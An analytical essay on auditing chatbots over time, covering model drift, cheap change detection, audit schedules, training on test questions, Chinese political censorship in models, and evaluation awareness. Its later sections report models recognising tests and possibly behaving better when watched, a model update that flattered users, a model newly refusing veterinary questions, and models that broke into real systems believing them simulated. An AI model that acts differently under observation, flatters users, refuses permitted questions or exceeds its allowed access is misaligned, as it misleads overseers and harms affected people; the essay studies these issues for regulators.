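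The state can resolve much of the disagreement by publishing its rules but keeping its questions secret. Driving examiners do this when they test learners on published traffic laws without revealing the route. The electoral commission in the invented country could announce that chatbots must attribute claims of fraud to the people who make them, without revealing the wording of its questions. Companies would know what to aim for but couldn't just memorise the answers. Publishing a rule would be slower than changing it by telephone, and it would not suit a government that wants to hide the topic itself.

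Publishing rules doesn't by itself stop companies from being too cautious. The companion rules were public, but companies still seem to have removed tutors and writing partners that the rules allowed. Two Chinese legal scholars, Dong and Wang, argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that the rules define their main concepts poorly and don't make clear who has to comply. They recommend combining a general definition with a list of examples. With such a list, ByteDance could have checked whether a Spanish tutor with a name and a fixed personality counted as a companion.

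## Keeping results valid when the model changes

A test result can go out of date while every rule stays the same, because the company can change the model.

### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways this happens. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it runs that model, for example by adding a filter or changing a default setting. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed its Fable 5 model with the same weights and a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Google did this on 8 October, when it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the switch in a changelog, but the model's replies did not indicate the change.

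*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) writes the problem as *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s*, where *i* is the name of the service, *c* is the context of the call (the date, the user, the region), and *s* is the configuration that answers. A test result stays usable only if the name leads to the same *s* in every context where people rely on the result. Otherwise the result may still be true of the system the inspector tested, but nobody can tell whether that system is the one in use. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

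The best-known early evidence comes from Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who compared GPT-4 in March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's computer code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% "without any version change". The quoted phrase seems to be wrong, because the 2023 study explicitly compared different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). The study is good evidence that an update can change a model a great deal, but weak evidence of unannounced changes.

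Newer studies also found that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between two tests of ChatGPT-5, two months apart. OpenAI can use that name for updated versions, so the product itself could have changed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model whose name, according to Anthropic, refers to a fixed snapshot. The model's answers still drifted between June and August 2026, and it began to refuse two veterinary questions. A new safety filter could explain the refusals, since Facchini found that Anthropic's promise of stability doesn't cover filters.

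### The same audit on three dates

Facchini ran one audit three times over 13 months. In each call, a model read a pitch for a startup and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Each comparison over time used the same pitch and varied only the founder's name, pronouns and university. The names signalled two genders and six origins. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country. This gave 216 founder profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per pitch.

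| Date | Models and pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 models, 1 pitch | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 models, 1 pitch | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 models, 6 pitches | 194,400 |
| Total | | 248,400 |

By the second date, Facchini could no longer test Google's gemini-2.0-flash, Mistral's mistral-large-2411 or DeepSeek-V3.1, which Together AI had hosted. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name, and in October OpenAI announced that it would shut this model down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy is to give six for such models. Mistral had also given three months instead of its stated six.

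For the surviving model, Facchini compared nine effects, such as the advantage of an elite degree or a French name. A joint test of all nine gave *p* = 0.005, so a difference this large would be rare if nothing had changed. The advantage of an elite degree fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount offered, or from about €17,000 to €13,000. Five weeks later it was 0.38, so the drop over the year looks larger than the model's usual variation. The advantage of a French name fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero.

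The evidence for a change in each separate effect is weaker. The 5,400 answers concern only 36 founder names, so they aren't 5,400 independent pieces of evidence. When Facchini treated names as the unit of evidence and corrected for making nine comparisons, no single effect had changed significantly. The joint test is significant even with names as the unit. So the overall pattern changed, but the study doesn't show which part of it did.

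The cause is also unknown. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so the questions didn't change. But OpenAI could have changed how it runs the model or put a different model under the same name, and the answers aren't enough to tell which. The 2025 records also don't show which model replied.

Some findings held when the models changed. With the original pitch, graduates of elite universities had an advantage in all 16 runs, across five providers. A regulator who only wanted to know whether such models favour these graduates would have received the same answer each time, but relying on the details would have been a mistake. DeepSeek's newer model gave founders from elite universities an advantage of 33 percentage points in the chance of getting funded, up from 7 in the older one. Among founders who were funded, the gap shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400, so an audit that looked only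 at the amounts would have recorded an improvement.

Facchini suggests auditing a whole class of models so that the results stay valid when any one of them is replaced. This makes sense for a bias that many models learn from similar training data. It seems less promising for political answers, which depend on each company's safety training and filters. Chinese chatbots answered differently about the same forbidden topics in August 2025, so a pass for one model is weak evidence about its competitors or its successor.

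### How an outsider can detect a change

A regulator can't run thousands of questions on every service every day, but it can run a small check that shows when a full test is worth the cost. The check has four steps:

1. Soon after the full test, ask the service a fixed set of prompts many times and store the answers.
2. Ask the same prompts again later, with the same settings.
3. Compare the two sets of answers and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.
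4. If that probability is below a limit chosen in advance, sound the alarm and run the full test.

The limit is the false-alarm rate. The repetition in the first step matters because a model can give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when they asked the same versions again.

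Suppose the electoral commission in the invented country asks a chatbot "Was the March election stolen?" 200 times in May and 200 times in June. The chatbot refuses 12 times in May and 26 times in June. The commission mixes all 400 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 200, and records the difference in refusals. It repeats this thousands of times. About 3% of the random splits produce a difference of 14 or more, so the change triggers the alarm at a 5% limit but not at a 1% limit.

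Comparing whole answers is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect that a model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x" and ask for one token (a word or part of a word). Some services also return the probabilities that the model assigned to the likeliest tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, but almost any change to the weights shifts their averages. However, they were available from only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models.

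*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from replies alone. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so the model should always pick the most likely token. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny numerical differences decide which one the model picks. The researchers find these prompts by sending many short random inputs three times each and keeping those that draw different replies. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the model then picks the same token every time.

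| Method | Study | Accuracy score | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 2025 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 2025 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer answers | 2025 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Tied tokens | 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Comparison of longer answers, temperature zero | 2026 | 0.88 | $67 |

The accuracy score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more likely to have changed than an unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is equal to guessing. The two studies used different sets of small models, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The costs are for one service at GPT-4.1 prices.

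The score doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which depends on the limit the tester chooses, but the rate can be estimated for tied tokens. If two tokens are equally likely and the model hasn't changed, three replies to the same prompt will all match a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), so asking one prompt three times is an unreliable way to detect a change. With five such prompts, the chance that every prompt gives three identical replies is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

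Both groups also monitored commercial services. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 of them every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. They used a strict threshold, so they probably missed some. They asked several providers to confirm the changes, but none did, and Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details. The 2026 study used the newer method and found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services within 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected an old Mistral model's name to an entirely different model.

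### What the alarm misses

These alarms detect almost any change to the model, including many that don't matter to a regulator, so an alarm is a reason to check again but a poor basis for a fine. New hardware or different system instructions can set one off. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that different instructions may cause a text-based test to wrongly flag an honest provider for swapping models. An earlier text-based test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models.

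They can also miss changes that matter a great deal. If a company adds "Jiangyou" to its keyword filter, the reply to "x" stays exactly the same. A state that tests political content therefore needs a second alarm with questions from its own specification. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for this, the share of fixed requests for which the type of outcome changes between two versions:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

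Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with request *x*, such as answering or refusing. If 21 of 300 outcomes change, *D* is 7%. Outcomes may vary that much between runs of the same version, so the tester should first run the old version twice on the same requests to find its normal rate. *D* also misses a chatbot's switch from reporting the court's ruling to calling the election stolen, because the chatbot answers both times, so someone still has to score the content.

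A provider may also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect. If 5% of requests go to the cheaper model, a daily check with 15 requests will miss it on 46% of days (0.95¹⁵). *API-TAIL* allows its test a false alarm rate of up to 10% for any honest service, which is tolerable for one investigation but far too high for a daily check.

Both cheap methods work through the API, and a provider can make them harder to use. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. Public chat apps normally don't let users set the temperature. A regulator can use the API to monitor the model cheaply, but it still has to test the app to learn what the public sees, because the two can behave differently.

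### Daily checks and false alarms

Suppose a regulator checks one unchanged service every day with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and over a year the regulator should expect about 18. If it checked all 1,245 of China's filed services this way, it should expect about 62 false alarms every day.

A stricter limit reduces false alarms, but a small real change might go unnoticed for longer. To keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at about 5% per service, the daily chance has to be about 0.014% (5% divided by 365). The same 1,245 services would then produce about 62 false alarms a year, which a testing agency could handle. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general form of such an alarm, which sounds the first time a running measure of change exceeds a threshold *b*. A higher *b*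 means fewer false alarms and slower detection.

Sequential tests handle repeated checking better because their false-alarm limit applies to the whole period. In one kind, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets part of it on each new result, wagering that the service has changed. If the service hasn't changed, the bets are fair or slightly unfavourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A tester who reports a change only when the money reaches 20 units can therefore check after every result and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm risk above 1 in 20.

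*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared the two approaches on a related problem, detecting changes in an automated judge. An ordinary test at the 5% significance level, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams in one data set and 67% in another. The betting test raised one in about 3%. It also detected 97% of the real and simulated changes in the first data set and between 83% and 100% in the second.

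Li's experiment also shows how a change in the judge can look like a change in the chatbot. As with anchor questions, the remedy is a fixed set, here of old answers that people have already scored, but the judge has to keep rescoring them often enough. With 50 old answers and one rescored for every 20 new items, Li's system wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes to the chatbot in the first data set. With 200 old answers and one rescored for every five new items, it made no such errors in that data set.

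### Testing by the calendar or after an update

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires bias audits of hiring tools and makes employers publish a summary of the results. The city's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* makes them stop using a tool once its last audit is more than a year old, whether or not anyone has changed the tool since.

The 2025 monitoring found 0.86 changes per service per year. At that rate, about 58% of services would change at least once before a yearly audit expired (1 − *e*^−0.86). This estimate is only a rough guide to hiring tools, because most of the suspected changes affected models with published weights, and some services changed several times. None of the providers in Facchini's study promised a full year's notice before retiring a model.

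The city's law has other weaknesses that more frequent audits wouldn't fix. DCWP (2023), the city agency that enforces it, refers employers to anti-discrimination law for how to act on an audit's results, so a bad result doesn't automatically stop them from using the tool. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because the agency handled complaints poorly and its compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

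China requires companies to test again after each "important" update. This avoids retesting a chatbot that hasn't changed, and in principle it means a new model is tested at once. But the company decides which updates are important.

Outsiders can't use the Chinese registry to check that decision. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 filings and found that they list families of models, not versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single entry called "DeepSeek". One of the registers was meant to track updates, but only a few developers refiled in 2022 and 2023. An inspector who looks up DeepSeek's entry can't tell which model passed, though the regulators may know more from private contact with companies.

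Neither testing on a fixed schedule nor testing after each update is enough alone. Scheduled tests catch unannounced changes, but possibly months late. Tests after updates are prompt, but they require someone to report the update or outside monitoring to detect it. A regulator could require a short test after every change to the weights, system instructions or filters, and a full test if the results shift by more than their usual variation or the monitoring detects a change. A yearly full test would then catch changes that had been missed.

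*RADE* recommends testing each update on a fixed set of anchor questions and on a fresh set, which can reveal problems not covered by the anchors. Ideally the company would run both before releasing the new version, as the European code of practice requires for changes that would materially undermine the company's safety case.

### Records of which version answered

If a voter complains that a chatbot called the election stolen on 3 June, the electoral commission needs to know what was running that day. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt templates and settings were in use on that channel at the time, which users were getting a new release, who approved the release, and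 whether anyone made an emergency fix. In many companies this information is scattered across code logs, configuration files and emails.

Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological log that reveals any later tampering. It would record technical changes, approvals, exceptions, and handovers between the company that makes a model and the one that deploys it. Government inspectors could then cite a log entry for each test result, but they would still depend on companies to record every change honestly.

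Facchini recommends including a version label in each reply. This would help, but existing labels can change when the model hasn't, or stay the same when it has. OpenAI attached a "system fingerprint" to some replies to identify the configuration behind them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints for six model names between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt, settings and account. Even the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different fingerprints, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. A regulator could not keep up if it had to run a full test for every new fingerprint.

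Many of these differences may have no effect on the answers. One dated version of GPT-4o had 129 fingerprints in those two months, but Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in it between June and December 2025. The periods differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

Other labels stay the same when the model's behaviour may have changed. In Facchini's study, the advantage that Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 gave to an elite education rose from 0.71 to 0.88 within five weeks, while the label in each reply stayed the same. Facchini ran the pitch used for this comparison only once on each date, so part of the rise could be normal variation.

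Cryptographic attestation would give stronger proof. The provider runs the model in a protected area of a computer chip, which signs each reply together with a code that changes if the weights or settings change. Ristea and Mavroudis note that this needs special hardware, extensive engineering and a system for managing the keys, which doesn't yet exist for AI services. It also needs the provider's cooperation, which a state could make a condition of approval.

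### Users who get a different service

Even if a company treats inspectors like everyone else, its model may answer an inspector's account differently from a voter's. Ristea and Mavroudis list ordinary reasons for this, including regional versions, rules for particular accounts and new releases that reach only some users at first.

If a company gives a new version to 5% of users, an inspector with one account has a 95% chance of seeing only the old one. The inspector would need 59 independently assigned accounts for a 95% chance of seeing the new version. Regional settings can also affect what an inspector sees. A chatbot might follow the election rules in the capital's language but ignore them for citizens abroad, because the company applies its national filter by location.

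Tools can change a chatbot's answers even when the model stays the same. A chatbot that searches the web may answer correctly on Monday and repeat a false rumour on Tuesday because new pages have appeared. Testers should store the pages the chatbot used with each answer. Without them, testers can't tell whether a later answer differs because of a change in the model or in what the search found.

Memory is harder to test. A voter may have told a chatbot for months that the March election was stolen, and the service may add notes about this to every new chat. The chatbot might then agree with the voter but give a neutral answer to an inspector with an empty history. Switching memory off, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared websites with APIs, makes tests easier to repeat, but those tests can't detect problems that memory causes. The commission could instead create accounts with invented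 histories, such as a supporter of each candidate and a person with no interest in politics, and ask the same questions from each one.

The number of combinations of settings grows quickly. Three regions, two account types, memory on or off and web search on or off make 24 versions of the service, and asking each one 1,000 questions would produce 24,000 answers to score. A regulator could run the full test on the most common combination and a short one on the others. It should publish the settings next to the score, because a pass for a new account in the capital with web search off applies to very few users.

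## How a pass can mislead

A chatbot can pass a test and still behave worse in use, even if neither the rules nor the model has changed since. The company may have trained the model on the test questions. The tester's account may run under different conditions than a user's. Or the model may answer differently because the prompt looks like a test.

### Training on the questions

In *Chatbots Are Cheating on Their Benchmark Tests*, Reisner (2025) objects that AI programs train on questions that testers later ask them, which makes it hard to tell whether the programs are improving. The Chinese standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation suggests a similar practice as a safety measure. Companies would build a bank of questions that draw risky answers, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. A reviewer checks the training records for such measures.

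The 90% pass mark applies to a question bank that the standard describes separately, but the standard's rules on training and output testing don't stop a company from using the same questions for both. The company does have to separate the computing environment in which it trains the model from the one in which it runs the service.

A regulator has good reason to allow some practice on test questions, because practice can teach chatbots to follow the rules. Suppose a company in the invented country trains its chatbot on good answers to 400 questions about the March election. If the chatbot then also reports the court's ruling correctly to a voter who writes in slang or assumes that the fraud is proven, the training has taught it the rule. If it answers well only on the 400 questions and close copies of them, it has only been fitted to the test, even though its score on the 400 is the same.

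Fresh questions can tell these cases apart. Before training begins, the tester splits a bank of 2,000 questions at random, gives the company one half and locks the other half away. The random split makes the halves about equally hard. In this invented example, the tester asks both halves before and after the training:

| | 1,000 practised questions | 1,000 held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 80% |
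| After training | 96% | 88% |

Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.4 points between the two scores after training, so the 8-point gap is real. The model improved by 8 points on questions it had never seen, so it did learn, but the other 8 points it gained on the practised half don't carry over to new questions. A company that reported the 96% from the practised half would pass, even though the better estimate of its model's behaviour is 88%, a failing score.

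A random split is too lenient if the bank contains several rewordings of each question, because some of them end up in both halves. The tester can avoid this by holding back whole topics or writing new questions after training ends. OpenAI made a related distinction in a September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which specifies which of its tests of the model's conduct it built after training. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results.)

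A company can also fit its model to a test by trying many versions and submitting the best, even if it trains on none of the questions. A model whose true rate is 89% has about a 17% chance of scoring at least 90% on 1,000 questions. If the company makes 20 such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 98% (1 − 0.83²⁰). Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance is lower. Testing the chosen version on a fresh sample of questions would remove most of the advantage.

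Official questions can lose their value too. Officials test through accounts on the company's own system, so the company could keep the questions and practise on them before a repeat test. The EU's power to switch off logging is meant to address this sort of problem.

### Agencies that prepare companies

Chinese companies can pay consultants to prepare them for the official test, and at least one local government has offered to pay the consultants. In October 2025, an industrial development office in Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, published the tender *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务* (2025), with a budget of 1.25 million yuan. It asked for one contractor to give local companies at least 40 coaching sessions on filings and 20 on local registration, and to run at least 15 safety tests on their algorithms by the end of August 2026.

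The tender describes these tests as routine monitoring to catch illegal content early. It sets out a plan for repeated testing at public expense, which the CAC's announcements don't describe in detail. But the tests lead to advice on what to correct, not a penalty, and the tender sets no question count or pass mark. The district wants every company that needs a filing to get one, so the testing is closer to a free advisory service than to an inspection.

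A firm that coaches companies and also tests their models has a conflict of interest, because a bad result reflects on its own coaching. The rules for choosing the contractor also favour coaching experience. Bidders can earn up to six points for staff who have guided companies through filings, but none specifically for staff who have tested models.

Coaching can still be useful. The company in Hangzhou that failed without a clear explanation might have saved months if someone had told it what the officials expected. An agency can teach companies the rule for describing a contested event, but one that collects questions from past clients and sells the right answers mostly helps companies pass the test. If many companies buy the same collection, all their scores will rise together. Officials could check for this by comparing coached companies' results on familiar questions with their results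 on new ones.

### Test conditions and ordinary use

Car regulators learned from Volkswagen how much a test result can depend on the test conditions. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. Two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American standard allowed, although both models had passed the official laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

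In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised laboratory tests and ran the full emission controls only during them. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

From September 2017, the EU also required road tests for new car models. Traffic, hills and weather make these tests less repeatable, so the EU at first let diesel cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. In 2020, it cut the multiple for new models to 1.43. A regulator who tests chatbots through ordinary accounts faces the same trade-off. The results are closer to what users get but vary more, so the regulator needs a wider margin before it can call a score a failure.

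There is no public evidence that an AI company has programmed a chatbot to recognise inspectors and behave better for them. The closest report comes from the Shanghai developer, who said some companies blocked all questions about Xi after approval. Those companies would have changed the product after the test, so the chatbot would not have needed to recognise inspectors.

Conditions also differ for ordinary reasons. Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better in the company's own app than through the API without system instructions. The safety rules in the app's hidden instructions helped with both single questions and longer conversations. A tester who used only the app would therefore overestimate the safety of another company's product built without such instructions. Testing only the bare API would underestimate the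 app's safety.

Fixes can widen this gap. When testing showed that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by changing the app's instructions. This protected app users, but a business using the API would have had to write similar instructions itself.

A safeguard can also change which model answers the test questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that a safeguard redirected about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, from Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, so nobody was cheating, but the firm's score for Fable 5 partly measured Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, published one score that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal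 as a failure.

The blended score is the right one for a regulator interested in what the public sees, but only if the test has the same mix of questions as ordinary use. A test full of biology questions would trigger the older model far more often than a typical user does.

The CAC could measure the effect of using its own test accounts by asking the same 1,000 fresh questions through them and through ordinary accounts within a few hours. With scores near 90%, a gap of more than about 2.6 percentage points would be hard to explain by chance. Such a gap would show that conditions differed between the accounts, but not that the difference was intentional.

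### Models that recognise a test

Even when a tester's account and software are identical to an ordinary user's, the wording of a prompt can reveal that it comes from a tester. Researchers call a model's ability to notice this "evaluation awareness". They measure it by examining what the model writes, by examining its internal activity, or by asking it directly.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with two co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions, and answered up to five such questions after each one. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model, because a set that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another.

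They then calculated how often a model gave a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In all three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest:

| Developer | Lowest-scoring model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
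| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Li and colleagues treat these numbers as an upper limit, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores may also partly reflect which model wrote the transcripts. All six models in a side experiment judged Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts to be the most like real use, and differences between the models that wrote the transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

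Models from Chinese developers show signs of the same ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with published weights, including two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a classifier can pick up differences in style that don't affect the model's answer.

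Developers' own reports show that recognition is common in some tests, though the numbers depend heavily on the test:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) gave signs of recognising a test in about 13% of automated test transcripts, mostly in contrived or unusual scenarios, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions*. Li and colleagues cite another figure from the same system card, a rise from 20% to 80% over the course of training.
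- Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) recognised so many scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime that Anthropic withheld the full results. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations.
- Claude Mythos Preview (2026) had internal activity suggesting a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*. The model also mentioned tests about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and different phrasing.
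- Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic found only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

Recognition inflates a score only if it also changes the answers. Let *r* be the chance that the model recognises a test prompt, and *f* the chance that it mistakes a real prompt for a test. Let *a* be its rate of bad answers when it takes a prompt for a test, and *b* the rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, the true failure rate exceeds the measured one by

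(*r* − *f*) × (*b* − *a*).

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test prompts as tests and mistakes 20% of real prompts for tests. Suppose also that it fails on 4% of the prompts it takes for tests and 10% of the others. Its failure rate would be 5.2% in testing but 8.8% with users. If it failed on 10% of prompts in both cases, recognising tests would make no difference.

We learn a lot about *r* and *f* from the studies, but much less about *a* and *b*. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that test recognition partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called for more realistic tests. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test recognition changed safety-related behaviour. Test recognition therefore affects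 behaviour in at least some models, but the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

A model may also misbehave because it believes it is being tested, so a bad test result can mislead as well as a good one. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026, its models were told that they were in a simulation, treated real systems as part of the test, and broke into them. The company's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Partly because of such incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

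None of these studies measured whether models recognise the political questions in a Chinese company's bank as a test. A short question about Taiwan gives fewer clues than an elaborate story about blackmail, and users ask it too. But a list of neatly worded questions, one for each of 31 risks, doesn't read much like a chat. Questions that copy the way people type would probably be harder to recognise.

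### What better tests would cost

Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts are the most direct way to deal with differences in test conditions. Outsiders already test Chinese chatbots this way. *Controlling information in the age of AI* put the same series of questions to three of them, including Alibaba's Qwen, and found that all three closely followed the government's positions. The researchers set their accounts to New York and the language to simplified Chinese, so a user in Shanghai might have received different answers. A state can more easily choose where its accounts are located.

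An official who tests refusals would soon reach the companies' limits on improper questions. Under the 2024 limit of five a day, the official could safely ask four, so a test with 300 such questions would take 75 days on one account, or one day on 75 accounts. The state could exempt its inspectors from the limit, but then the company would know which accounts belonged to them.

Regular testing would need a large but not unreasonable number of staff. If an examiner takes 30 seconds per answer, scoring 1,000 answers from each of China's 1,245 filed services takes about 10,400 hours, or a year's work for six people at 1,700 hours each. Doing this every month would take about 73 people, twice as many as the EU's evaluation unit had in August 2026. Automated scoring could reduce the number, but people would have to check it.

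Somebody also has to write unseen questions, and each becomes less useful once a company has had a chance to record it. Keeping the questions secret makes the test harder for outsiders to check, and companies publish little that could make up for this. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had a published safety result for the specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may well have tested the others privately. Regulators could publish retired questions with sample answers, which would let outsiders judge how hard the test had been without helping companies prepare for the next one.

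Samples of real conversations avoid the problem of test recognition, because they are not tests. They also show how often users receive a bad answer, which a bank of provocative questions can't show. But serious failures are rare in ordinary use. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a forbidden answer, examiners have to read about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

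The harm to privacy is much greater. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and politics, and a state that samples chats to see how a model discusses the president also learns which citizens asked about him. Removing names helps only a little when the text identifies the writer. A company could analyse the chats itself and report only totals, but then the regulator would again depend on the company. Researchers can use chats that people have chosen to share, as Li and colleagues did, but those people may not be typical users.

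Testers can also replay real conversations with a new model. They remove the last reply and let the new model write another, so the user's messages are real and no new user is involved. Li and colleagues found that this doesn't hide every clue. Even after replacing the last nine messages with its own, a model still rated conversations begun by Claude as more like real use than those begun by GPT or Gemini. The method also requires access to real users' chats.

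Evaluators inside a company can check whether the test questions were in the training data, which outside testers can't do. In *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*, Faisal (2026) reports that during 2026 Chinese police cyber units inspected how registered AI services handled data. More than 60% of the companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, and over 200 services failed cybersecurity requirements. These findings show how many problems can go undiscovered in officially listed services, though they don't concern the chatbots' answers. The police didn't say how many companies they had inspected or name any of them, so users of a registered chatbot couldn't tell whether it was among those with problems.

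## What the tests do to model behaviour

Several studies since 2025 have found that Chinese chatbots refuse political questions about China much more often than American ones, and that their answers more often follow the Party's line. It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from the official tests, because the companies also have to obey the law, train on text from a censored internet and avoid offending officials.

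### Where a company can build in compliance

A company can change a chatbot's political answers through its training data, its safety training or the filters around the finished model.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, point out that decades of censorship have left large gaps in Chinese web text, especially about protests. A model trained on that text may know little about protests even if its developer removed nothing from the training data.

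Some of the Chinese text used to train models repeats state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. It found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, contain long passages that also appear in news scripted or selected by the state. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

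Waight and colleagues then gave Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text, extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model's answers described China as an autocracy. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that after 64,000 articles, the retrained model's answers described China as democratic. Training data can therefore add official phrasing to a model's answers as well as leave gaps in them.

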